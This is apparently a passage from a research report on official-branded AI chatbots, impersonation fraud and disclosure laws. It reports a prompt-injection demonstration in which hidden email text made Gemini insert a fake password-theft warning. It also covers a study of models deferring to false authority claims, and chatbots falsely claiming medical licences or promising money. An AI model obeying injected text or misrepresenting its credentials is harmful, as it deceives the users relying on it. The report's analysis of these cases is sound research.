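In May 2025, California launched a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE on the website of its fire agency, Cal Fire. The governor's office promised "quick, reliable answers" and emergency information in close to real time (*California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages*, 2025). Citibot, a South Carolina company that sells chatbots to local governments, built the chatbot (KPBS, 2025). A resident who sees Cal Fire's name might reasonably think that firefighters keep the answers up to date.

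The news organisation CalMatters tested the chatbot that summer. It correctly answered basic questions about the agency and questions about which fires were active. But it could not tell people about evacuation orders or accurately say how much of a particular fire was contained, according to Route Fifty's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025), which republished the investigation. R Street Institute's *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* adds that the chatbot's containment information for the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was almost a week out of date.

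An outdated containment figure might lead residents to leave home unnecessarily if firefighters had since gained ground, or to stay too long if the fire had broken through their lines. Like the housing ministry's wrong deadline, it would look the same on the page as a current figure.

The missing evacuation orders could also mislead people, because someone who asks whether to leave and gets only general wildfire advice may conclude that there is no order for their street. In California, local authorities such as county sheriffs order evacuations, which may help explain why the fire agency's chatbot lacked them. A resident in a hurry is unlikely to know who issues the orders.

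Small changes in wording also changed the chatbot's answers. KQED's *Cal Fire Rolled Out an AI Chatbot* reports that the chatbot gave a specific list of supplies when reporters asked what to put in an "evacuation kit", but not when they asked about a "go bag" or a "wildfire ready kit". This matters little to people preparing in the spring, but those who can already smell smoke may not have time to try other phrases and may not realize that another would work.

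Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies how governments use AI, told CalMatters that evaluation should be a standard part of launching such a system. A basic test would be to ask the chatbot about every active fire each hour, with the question phrased several ways, and compare the answers with the agency's own records. CalMatters did not measure whether residents acted on the chatbot's answers.

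### When there is no time to check

People in danger often have to act before they can compare sources. Suppose a family has 20 minutes before a fire blocks the road, and needs 15 of them to pack the car and help a grandparent into it. That leaves five minutes to find out whether they should go, including any time spent checking the chatbot's answer. The volunteers who followed the emergency robot through a smoky hallway had a similar problem.

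It can also be hard to check the advice against a better source. A caller who doubts what they hear on 911 has no more official number to call, as they would if they doubted a text message from their bank. They also hear the answer only once and have no link to open or page to reread. Relying on the name of the service may be sensible here, since waiting for certainty could be more dangerous than following imperfect advice.

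Ask CAL FIRE offers information in 70 languages, which could help people who cannot read warnings in English. But these people may also have the fewest other sources to check its answers against, so they would be the least able to notice an outdated one.

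## Impersonation of officials and institutions with AI

Fraudsters pose as tax offices, banks and police forces because people who would ignore a stranger may do what these institutions tell them. Anyone who follows such a message is over-complying, since the institution never sent it. Fraud is therefore evidence of what a false label can do, but this evidence is hard to interpret because fraudsters choose the label, the story and the target together, and most of what governments know about the results comes from complaints.

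### What people report losing

Americans reported losing about $920 million to government impersonators and nearly $1 billion to business impersonators in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Among business impersonators, fake banks took the most money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses to government impersonation at $798 million. The news site MeriTalk gives the FBI's figures for 2024.

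| Government impersonation | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Rise in losses | Rise in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | $789 million | about $920 million | 17% | 40% |
| FBI | $406 million | $798 million | 97% | 87% |

Both agencies reported rising losses, but at different rates. In the FTC's data, reports grew faster than losses, so the average loss per report fell by about a sixth. The FTC attributes part of the growth in reports to text messages about overdue road tolls, which used the names of real toll programmes and threatened late fees or a suspended vehicle registration. Many people probably reported these texts without having paid anything. In the FBI's data, the average loss hardly changed and was about $24,600 in 2025. Adding the two totals together could count some losses twice, because one victim can complain to both agencies.

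Impersonation also causes losses that the FBI records under other crime types, because it assigns each complaint only one. Business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as a company's executives or suppliers, cost $3.0 billion in 2025, and fake technical or customer support cost $2.1 billion.

People aged 60 or over filed 27% of the FBI's government impersonation complaints and suffered 52% of the losses. Their average loss was about $47,900, roughly three times the average for everyone else. Older people may have more savings to lose, so the gap doesn't show that an official label persuades them more easily.

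### What the complaints leave out

GovExec's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) suggests that these scams work because people associate institutions with authority and urgency. That is plausible, but complaints can't confirm it because nobody knows how many people ignored each kind of message. Suppose fraudsters send ten million texts in a toll agency's name and one million in an unknown shop's, and 10,000 people pay the fake agency while 2,000 pay the fake shop. The agency's name would appear in five times as many complaints, but it would have been less effective, because only 0.1% of the people who saw it paid, compared with 0.2% for the shop.

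Complaint counts also exclude victims who never realise they were cheated or who report the fraud to the wrong place. In April 2025 the FBI warned that scammers were impersonating its complaint centre, and in September it warned of fake versions of the centre's website.

The figures are even less informative about AI. The FBI tagged only 260 of the 32,424 government impersonation complaints as "AI related", and these accounted for $7.1 million, or about 0.9% of the losses. It applies the tag when a complaint contains a reference to AI, so the count depends largely on what victims noticed. The bureau suggests that many victims of investment scams do not realise how much AI was involved.

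Victims would struggle to notice a synthetic voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short recordings of scam calls to 22 people. AI voices and human speakers read the same scripts, which covered bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Participants classified 37.5% of the recordings correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Most mistook six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI. The below-chance score suggests that they relied on misleading clues, such as pauses and filler words, which the researchers had put into both kinds of recording. But the study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, and other voices might have been easier to tell apart.

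*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* describes a much larger survey experiment, in which 4,100 US adults each heard or read one call. Phishing means tricking people into giving up information or money by posing as someone they trust. Participants recognised about 70% of the AI voices as AI, but they mistook human callers for AI more than half the time, so they seem to have been suspicious of callers in general. The FBI's 260 complaints could therefore include some about human callers and leave out victims who spoke to a machine without knowing it.

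Even if we knew exactly which fraudsters used AI, we would not know how much AI added to the losses, because many victims might have paid a human caller too. The survey's researchers think the main danger is that AI makes scams cheaper to run. They estimate that a phone scam with human callers on US wages would lose about $27 an hour, while some AI systems would make $1 to $3 an hour before development costs. These estimates are rough because they rest partly on what people said they would do. But if they are right, AI could greatly increase fraud without making any official label more persuasive, because scammers could make more calls. If one person in a thousand believes a caller posing as the tax office, ten times as many calls will find about ten times as many victims.

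### An invented government agency

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues ran a fake scam to avoid the problems with complaints. The researchers, from Rush University in Chicago and an investor education foundation, invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force", which supposedly handled files needed for Social Security and Medicare benefits. Between October and December 2021 they contacted 644 older people already in a long-running study of ageing. Their average age was 85.6, and 82 had dementia.

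Each person was sent two letters about a possible breach of their account, and the 223 with email addresses on file also got emails. A live caller then tried to phone everyone up to twice, said that there had been suspicious activity on the account, and asked whether the person had authorised it. The researchers sorted people by what they did on the phone:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
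| Did not answer or call the agency | 441 | 68.5% |
| Spoke to the agency but were sceptical and gave no information | 97 | 15.1% |
| Spoke to the agency without scepticism, or gave information | 106 | 16.4% |

The 16.4% understates how persuasive the call was, because most participants never heard it. Of the 203 who spoke to the agency, 106 (52%) went along with it. Nearly three-quarters of those 106 gave personal information, and close to 5% of all 644 participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The other quarter or so of the 106 simply showed no suspicion, which is much weaker evidence that a fraudster could have robbed them.

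The people who didn't answer may not have recognised a scam either. Many were probably out or never pick up calls from unknown numbers, and would have missed a genuine call about their benefits too. The researchers also recorded 246 visits to the fake agency's website but could identify only 20 of the visitors, so some people in the first group may have responded online.

Seventeen people phoned the agency after getting a letter or email, and 12 of them (71%) complied, compared with 51% of those who answered a call. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people who call in are more vulnerable. With so few callers, though, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 43 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

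The people who went along with the agency knew the least about scams. Those who were sceptical scored highest on financial literacy, answering 80% of questions correctly, compared with 73% for those who went along. The groups did not differ reliably in age, education, income, loneliness or general trust in other people, which is different from trust in the government. Dementia explains little of the result, since 91 of the 106 people who went along did not have it. When the researchers excluded people with dementia, awareness of scams was the only one of the three main differences that remained clear.

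The task force did not exist, so nobody could have had past experience of it. Its name may still have persuaded people because it sounded like a government body and mentioned Social Security and Medicare, which nearly all older Americans depend on. This would fit Milgram's suggestion that people respond to the type of institution more than to its reputation. Yu and colleagues think that a real agency's name, or the pressure that real fraudsters apply, would have fooled more people. But participants had spent years answering researchers' questions about their health and finances, which may have made them more willing to answer a caller's.

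The experiment used only a government name, so it can't show how much that name increased compliance. Some people might have told a polite caller from a private pensions company just as much. Suppose 52% of the people reached would comply with a government agency and 40% with a company. An experiment would need to reach about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Since only about a third of the participants spoke to the caller, researchers would have to contact more than 850 people per group.

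### Which false senders people believe

An earlier experiment did compare senders. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) phoned 3,000 staff at Arizona State University without warning during one week in March 2017. A recorded message gave a reason for the call and asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number. The researchers did not record the digits. They counted anyone who entered something as possibly tricked, unless the person said afterwards that they had been unconvinced.

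The researchers presented some calls as coming from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. They presented others as coming from "W-2 Administration", an invented university office named after the tax form that shows an employee's wages. They had wanted to use the real human resources department's name, but the department objected.

The fake tax agency calls possibly tricked 3 of 600 people (0.5%), and the fake university office calls possibly tricked 39 of 600 (6.5%). These percentages are low partly because most calls went to voicemail. The comparison is not quite fair, because the university calls showed a local area code and the tax calls showed a Washington, DC one. But when the researchers made tax calls from a local number, they tricked 6 of 300 people, compared with 21 of 300 for a similar university call. That gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about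 2 to 8, so the area code does not explain all of the university's advantage.

The tax agency's name worked less well than the payroll office's, even though the agency has far more power to punish people. Staff may have expected to hear from their employer about pay, and many had probably read about fake tax calls. The stories also differed, since the supposed tax agency threatened a lawsuit and the supposed university office said it would withhold pay. Fear doesn't seem to have mattered much in either case, as calls with a threat tricked 23 of 600 people and calls offering a bonus or an unclaimed tax refund tricked 19 of 600.

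Two sets of university calls differed only in whether the phone's screen showed the name "W-2 Administration". The calls possibly tricked 31 of 300 people when the name appeared and 21 of 300 when it did not. The paper's abstract describes a faked caller ID as having a significant effect, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.147). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 8 percentage points. An experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size.

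*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write phishing emails for 180 US workers, based on details the workers had supplied about their own jobs. Each worker rated about eight emails and said what they would do with them. The workers knew that every email was fake, so the study measured how convincing they found the emails, not whether the emails would have deceived anyone.

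| Apparent sender | Average rating (0 to 100) | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| A department or organisation | 55.2 | 31% |
| A named person | 59.9 | 35% |
| A named person who mentioned a real colleague | 65.7 | 47% |

Workers were least likely to say they would open the link when an email came from a department, but Francia and colleagues warn against concluding that the sender caused this. The model chose the senders, and it could mention a real colleague only when it had been given the most detail about the worker's job. Of the 358 emails written with that much detail, 300 mentioned the colleague, and workers said they would open the link in 47% of those. The published averages imply a figure of about 21% for the other 58. The extra detail therefore can't explain the whole advantage of emails that mentioned a colleague, though the emails that didn't may have been worse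 in other ways.

The survey of AI voices found a similar pattern. Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply with the caller. That rose to 36% when a cloned voice posed as a sister in distress. Based on the odds ratios in the summary, it was roughly 10% for a caller claiming to be from Mastercard, and no higher for one claiming to be from Gmail. An unknown caller asking for a donation got far more compliance than either company. But these callers asked for different things, and participants only imagined responding. The figures also include people who were unsure, so they are higher than the share who said yes.

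In all three studies, a connection to the person's life worked better than a well-known institution's name. This makes AI writing more worrying than a copied crest, because it lets fraudsters tailor messages to many more people. However, none of the studies compared the same message under an official name and an unofficial one, so it is unclear whether a crest would help a fraudster whose story was already convincing.

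### Cloned officials, fake arrests and a hijacked assistant

In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were posing as senior US officials in a messaging campaign, and in December it warned that the campaign was continuing. MeriTalk reports that the criminals used text messages and AI-generated voice messages to get into people's personal accounts. A convincing voice message combines an official's title with the official's voice, and someone who has worked with the official might respond to either. The FBI's loss figures don't separate this campaign from other government impersonation. To find out what the voice adds, researchers could play people the same message, with the same title, in either a generic voice or a cloned one and compare the responses.

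In India, fraudsters posing as police or other officials video-call people, accuse them of a crime such as money laundering, and tell them that they are under "digital arrest". They order the victim to stay on camera and talk to nobody else, sometimes for days, until the victim transfers money. Indian law has no such form of arrest, as Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in an October 2024 radio address. The fraud doesn't require AI, because a person in a uniform can pose as an officer.

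The FBI warned in November 2025 about criminals who pose as Chinese police to target Chinese speakers living in the United States, where Chinese police have no power to arrest anyone. A claim of authority can evidently frighten people even where the real institution has none, much as Bushman's firefighter got pedestrians to pay for parking.

A criminal may be able to use an institution's own AI assistant to deliver a false message, without copying the institution's branding. In July 2025, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, 0din, published a demonstration in which hidden text in an email made Google's Gemini add a false security warning to its summary of that email, with a claim that the reader's password had been stolen and a phone number to call. Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using this method against real users.

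The usual advice to check the logo and web address would not have helped here, because the reader was using Google's product. The false warning would have appeared as the assistant's own words, so even a reader who distrusts emails from strangers might have believed it. Unlike a credential invented by a chatbot, the warning would have been worded by an outsider. The demonstration showed that the warning could appear, but did not measure how many people would have called the number.

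### Orders, urgency and isolation

Fraudsters tell people exactly what to do, as did Milgram's experimenter, whose direct orders produced most of the severe shocks. But such orders can also expose the fraud, because the FTC tells the public that it will never demand money, make threats or tell anyone to transfer money. Anyone who knows this can tell that a message doing any of these things in the FTC's name is fake, even if the crest looks real.

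Workers in the email study made 161 comments about what a message asked them to do, and in 123 of these (76%) they gave the request as a reason for suspicion. The caller in the Rush experiment applied little pressure, and half the people who spoke to the agency went along with it. A direct order may work best after the victim has accepted that the caller is genuine, and may warn them if it comes too early. This is a guess, because the two studies involved very different people and messages.

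Urgency also has mixed effects. In 43 of the email study's 82 comments about urgency, workers described it as making a message more convincing, and in the other 39 as making it less convincing. One worker wrote that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another asked, "Why must this be urgent?" The FTC reports that some of the costliest scams start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that leads people to move their money to "protect" it. Like the volunteers in the smoky hallway, these people believe that waiting is dangerous, and they have just as little time to check, even though the fraudster invented the danger.

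The obedience research more strongly supports the role of isolation, since few of Milgram's participants went to the maximum shock after seeing others refuse. A victim of digital arrest who obeys the order to talk to nobody can't hear a relative say that the police don't work this way. The constant video call may also give the fraudster some of the control that Milgram's experimenter lost when he left the room.

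The Arizona calls show how quickly people can recognize a scam and warn each other when they are free to talk. The university's journalism school identified the calls as a scam less than three hours after they began, and soon emailed a warning to its staff. The researchers saw no clear drop in responses afterwards, but the school made up less than 2% of the people they were calling, so this is weak evidence of whether the warning worked.

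The comparison with Milgram has limits. A fake police officer threatens prison, which Milgram's experimenter could not do, and victims of fraud usually believe they are protecting themselves, not hurting somebody else. Victims may therefore comply without feeling any duty to obey.

### Language models that defer to authority

People can ask a chatbot whether a suspicious message is genuine, and companies can use language models to filter email. This helps only if claims of authority sway the model less than they sway its user. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that many models are easily swayed by such claims.

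Researchers asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a note saying that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer as correct. In seven of the models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five models with openly available weights, more hesitant wording changed the fewest answers and the words "verified source" changed the most. A note that stated an unrelated fact changed at most 2.9%. The models were therefore responding to the claim of authority and not just to an extra sentence.

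Most of the models deferred more to the supposed source than to a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. AI companies already train models not to agree with everything a user says. Kumar and Chopra asked whether that training could also protect models from false sources, which would be likely if both kinds of deference had the same cause inside the model.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts that contained the false source, and subtracted the average for prompts without it. The result, scaled to length 1, is a "direction" v that captures what the source adds. They found a second direction for the user's claim in the same way. They could then remove a direction from the model's internal state h while it was answering:

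h′ = h − (h · v)v

The term h · v measures how much of the direction is present, and the subtraction takes out exactly that much. In a simplified case with two numbers, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). In Qwen3.5, one of the openly available models, removal reduced agreement with the wrong answer by these amounts:

| Direction removed | When a source gave the wrong answer | When a user gave it |
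|---|---|---|
| Source | 70 percentage points | 17 percentage points |
| User | 11 percentage points | 42 percentage points |

Each removal mainly affected its own kind of deference, and two other models showed the same pattern. So a model that has learned not to defer to its users may still defer to a document labeled as verified. But in another model, OLMo-2, the researchers could not separate the effect of the source from the effect of the model's general assistant persona.

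The relevance to fraud is indirect, because asking a model whether a message is fake signals that the message's claims may be false, and a trivia question gives no such signal. Newer models may also do better than the eight in the study. Even a modest effect would matter, though. Suppose a filter catches 95 of every 100 fake messages, but would accept a tenth of those if they included a line claiming that the sender is verified. Adding that line would raise the number of fakes that get through from 5 to about 14.

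Researchers could test this by giving models real and fake official messages, each with and without such a claim. They would need to count both the real messages that the model rejects and the fakes that it accepts. A model that treated every mention of a tax office as a sign of fraud would reject fake tax messages, but it would also tell people to ignore real tax bills.

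## Laws on disclosure, official insignia and claimed credentials

Posing as a tax office to defraud people is illegal in most countries, with or without AI. A real ministry that puts its crest on an unreliable chatbot usually breaks no law, as long as it discloses that the chatbot is an AI. Legislators have mostly banned false statements about who or what is speaking, and a ministry that uses its own crest makes no such statement.

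### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the broadest disclosure duty. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect a few days earlier, delayed other parts of the Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), many of the rules for high-risk systems moved to December 2027 or August 2028. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period in Article 50 was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and it ended on 2 December 2026.

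Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must see or hear a notice that they are dealing with an AI by the time they first interact with it. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a sentence in the terms and conditions. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health, legal and financial advice. Providers can leave the notice out if an average user would have almost no doubt that the system is an AI.

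The requirement to identify as an AI also applies to official chatbots. The law exempts systems that police use to investigate crime, such as an AI posing undercover as a person, but not police chatbots that take crime reports from the public.

The duty falls on the provider, the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A ministry that builds its own chatbot is therefore a provider. The German university that put its own interface on OpenAI's model may be one too, because it arguably built a new system around the model. The Commission gives the example of a company that modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and puts its own name on it. It is less clear whether an institution that changes only the logo and colours becomes a provider. If it does not, the vendor remains responsible for the notice.

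The Commission says that the notice should help people avoid relying too much on AI and calibrate their trust. But people learn from the notice only that they are using an AI. The man with the housing form could know this and still assume that the ministry has checked the AI's answers about deadlines.

The Guidelines require more of AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and name the person or organisation it is acting for. The Commission says this is needed for transparency about "the delegation of authority and accountability". If a housing ministry used an agent to phone a tenant and arrange an inspection, the agent would have to say that it is an AI working for the ministry.

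That still would not tell the tenant whether the agent can change the date or cancel a payment, and a fraudster's agent could use the same words. The Commission mentions, only as an example, that digital identity wallets could hold electronic attestations that verify an agent's identity and what it has permission to do. These could partly address both problems, and they would be much harder to copy than a crest.

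The duty to name the organisation also has an uncertain legal basis. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI, and William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) points out that the Guidelines are not binding. A company could argue in court that the Commission has added a duty that is not in the Act.

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 100 of the Act caps fines for the EU's own institutions at €750,000. Under the Act, each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so a ministry might pay less than a private company, or nothing, for the same missing notice.

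Several US states have narrower disclosure laws:

| Law | In force since | Main requirement | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | A benefits chatbot, which does neither |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | May 2024, narrowed in May 2025 | Businesses must admit to using AI if a consumer clearly asks; licensed professionals must volunteer it in high-risk exchanges | Most consumers who don't ask |
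| California's law on AI messages to patients | January 2025 | Clinics and hospitals must label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human | Messages that a licensed professional has reviewed |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Businesses must disclose a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a human | Services outside trade and commerce |

These laws mainly protect customers and patients, so a chatbot in a state benefits office could fall outside all four. California's patient law is the most useful against undue authority because it also gives people someone else to ask.

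### Posing as a government or a business

The US Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in effect since April 2024, forbids anyone in commerce to pose as a government body, a public official or a business, or to misrepresent a connection with one. The rule applies whether a person or a machine delivers the message. It would probably also cover an invented agency, such as the "US Retirement Protection Task Force" in the Rush experiment, if a fraudster used the name to imply a link to the federal government.

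Civil penalties under the rule are harder to obtain when a chatbot spontaneously and falsely claims to work for a ministry. The FTC must show that the company knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unlawful. A company that had never seen its chatbot make such a claim could dispute this, at least until someone complained.

When the FTC issued the rule, it also proposed banning the impersonation of individuals, citing a surge in complaints and the threat from AI-generated deepfakes. The existing rule covers a caller who uses a cloned voice of a senior official, because the caller is posing as a government officer. Cloning the voice of somebody's sister to steal money is still fraud, but the rule doesn't cover it.

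A second proposal in the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) would have made suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that impersonators would use their products. This could have covered some sellers of voice-cloning tools. Suppliers are often easier to find than the fraudsters they serve, who may be abroad and use false names. But any company that sells a general-purpose model knows that some customers will misuse it, so a broad reading of "reason to know" could make it liable for frauds it had no practical way to prevent.

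In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with supplier liability "at this time" and arranged a hearing on the proposed ban on impersonating individuals. It does not appear to have issued a final rule on individuals since.

Older laws protect the symbols themselves. US federal law makes it a crime to display the Great Seal or the president's seal in a way that gives a false impression of government approval. Another statute restricts the use of names and emblems connected with Social Security and Medicare, and a disclaimer of any link to the government is no defence. Congress evidently expected some readers to notice the emblem and miss the disclaimer. Users could likewise notice a crest and miss the notice beside it saying that they are dealing with an AI. The Paris Convention requires member countries to stop businesses from using state emblems as trademarks without permission.

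All these rules depend on whether someone had permission or gave a false impression of having it. A ministry can authorise the use of its own crest, so none of them would stop it from putting that crest on a chatbot it had barely tested.

### Claiming a professional licence

Many US states make it a crime for an unlicensed person to use a title such as "M.D.", but it is less clear how such laws apply when a chatbot uses the title. California tried to settle the question with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), known as AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It has two main parts:

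- California can now enforce its existing limits on professional health titles against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functionality.
- An AI system must not use words that imply that a licensed human is providing its care or advice.

Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that called itself a doctor once in each of 1,000 conversations would commit 1,000 violations. The state's licensing boards can ask a court to stop the conduct. They already had some ways to act against misleading health services, but the Medical Board of California (2025) expected the bill to explicitly let them apply the title rules to AI companies.

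The statute refers to a "term, letter, or phrase" and does not mention pictures. In *AI in Healthcare Faces New Guardrails Under California's AB 489*, Bruton, Fruth and colleagues still advise companies that it covers icons and other design elements. That is sensible advice for a cautious company, but a court could decide that a picture, such as a cartoon doctor with a stethoscope, is not a term, letter or phrase.

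The California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence* is also broad, listing clinical terminology among the things that could lead a consumer to mistake an AI for a licensed provider. Almost any useful health chatbot has to use some clinical terms, so the board will need to distinguish a chatbot that explains depression from one that seems to be diagnosing it. The distinction matters because, in the financial-advice experiment, a professional writing style raised people's ratings of AI advice even without a title.

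AB 489 covers only health professions, so a chatbot could claim to be a licensed benefits adviser without breaking it. A chatbot could also use a health department's name without breaking it, provided it didn't imply that a doctor or nurse was involved, even if patients gave that name as much weight as a doctor's title.

Pennsylvania has used an older law against a chatbot that claimed to hold a medical licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks a state court to stop Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI, from practising medicine unlawfully. A state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. According to the petition, Emilie mentioned depression,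 offered him an assessment, and claimed that as a doctor it could decide whether medication might help. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave him an invalid licence number.

By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The petition does not show that any of them followed its advice. Under Pennsylvania's law, the state can obtain an order against unlicensed practice without proving that anyone followed the advice or was harmed by it. This makes such a law easier to enforce, but the case will provide little evidence about whether a false title makes people comply.

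Character.AI has a plausible defence, because people visit the site to talk to fictional characters, and it displays notices that the characters are not real people. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) identifies the main question as whether an AI character can cross from role-play into regulated medical conduct. A user who asks for a hospital scene probably wants the character to call itself a doctor. The investigator, however, described symptoms and asked whether Emilie was licensed in his home state. A false licence number makes the character seem more credible outside the story, because a real patient might rely on it.

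Pennsylvania also asked for a preliminary injunction, according to the Commonwealth's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. No ruling appears to have been reported by December 2026. If Pennsylvania wins, other states may be able to use their existing medical laws the same way, without passing a version of AB 489.

Illinois took a different approach in August 2025 and banned AI systems from providing therapy themselves, whatever titles they use. This avoids arguments about titles and pictures, but it blocks even a chatbot that gives good advice and discloses that it is a machine. Title laws allow such a chatbot, which is an advantage for people who cannot find or afford a therapist.

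### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer who lost money by relying on its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused his claim.

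The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, according to Business Law Today, so Moffatt could have checked it. The tribunal did not think he had to, because it saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* reports that the tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

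The idea behind the decision is old. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, compares the decision to a US case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. Sookman regrets that the tribunal explained so little about why the airline had been negligent. Air Canada had provided no evidence about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might have a better defence. Other courts also don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision.

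A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A user named Liang had asked an AI application about a university, and its answer described a campus that did not exist. When he challenged the answer, the application's reply offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI has no legal status of its own and that the developer had not authorised it to make commitments for the company. Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed and that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault instead of holding it responsible for every error.

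The two decisions come from different legal systems, but their facts also differ in ways that could matter in other jurisdictions. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares, which the airline had set it up to explain. Liang asked a general-purpose application about a university unconnected to it, and the application's output then claimed that it could promise money, though nobody had given it that power. A user has more reason to rely on an institution's chatbot for information about the institution's own rules than to rely on an extraordinary promise of compensation.

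By that comparison, the man with the housing form resembles Moffatt, because he asked the ministry's chatbot about the ministry's deadline. But governments often have protections that airlines lack. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US navy welder asked a navy employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The answer was out of date, and he lost six months of payments by relying on it. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the law did not authorise the payments, and an employee's mistake could not change that.

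The case was about a human adviser, but a chatbot's mistake is unlikely to bind a government more firmly than an employee's. An American who misses a statutory benefit deadline may therefore have no right to the money, even with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. People who follow an official chatbot because they hope for recourse if it is wrong may have a weaker claim against a government than against an airline, although the government's crest probably gives them more confidence. Some agencies can choose to waive a deadline or correct a mistake, so the result depends on the programme.

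### Rules that governments and AI companies set for themselves

Governments mostly regulate their own branding to make official services easy to recognise. The UK lets only services on GOV.UK web addresses use the site's crown and typeface. In 2023 guidance, the US government told federal agencies to use .gov or .mil addresses and consistent designs. These rules don't require a chatbot to meet an accuracy standard before it can use the official design.

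A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office also requires US agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI systems and to give people a way to appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for a decision with serious effects, such as refusing a benefit. A chatbot that only gives information may not qualify, even though a wrong answer from it can cause a claimant to miss a deadline and lose the same benefit.

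AI companies impose conditions on institutions that use their models. OpenAI's 2024 usage policies barred customers from impersonating a person or organisation without consent or a legal right to do so. Anthropic's 2025 policy barred its customers from using its models to convince people that they were talking to a human, and it required customer-facing chatbots to disclose that they were AI. A provider can enforce these terms by closing an account, without waiting for a court. It can do less about fraudsters who run an openly available model on their own computers.

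These policies have the same main limit as the public laws, because a ministry may use its own name. A vendor could require evidence of testing before a customer put a government crest on the vendor's model, but it would then have to judge whether a paying customer should be allowed to present the model as official.

### A truthful notice beside a genuine crest

Suppose the housing ministry's chatbot clearly says at the start that it is an AI, then gives the man the wrong deadline. The disclosure satisfies Article 50. The FTC's rule would not treat the crest on the page as impersonation because the ministry owns it, and AB 489 does not apply because the chatbot claims no professional licence. The EU's high-risk rules will cover systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, but probably not one that only explains the rules. The chatbot can therefore comply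 with all these laws even if the crest leads the man to trust it more than he should.

The label experiments give some support for stricter branding rules. In Israel, a ministry's symbols helped weak plans more than strong ones, and the German university's users trusted its chatbot more than ChatGPT, although both used the same model. A legislator could reasonably conclude that an institution should have to meet a condition before putting its crest on an AI system, such as publishing an independent accuracy test. Without such a rule, the institution benefits from its reputation from the first day, before anyone outside knows how often the chatbot is wrong.

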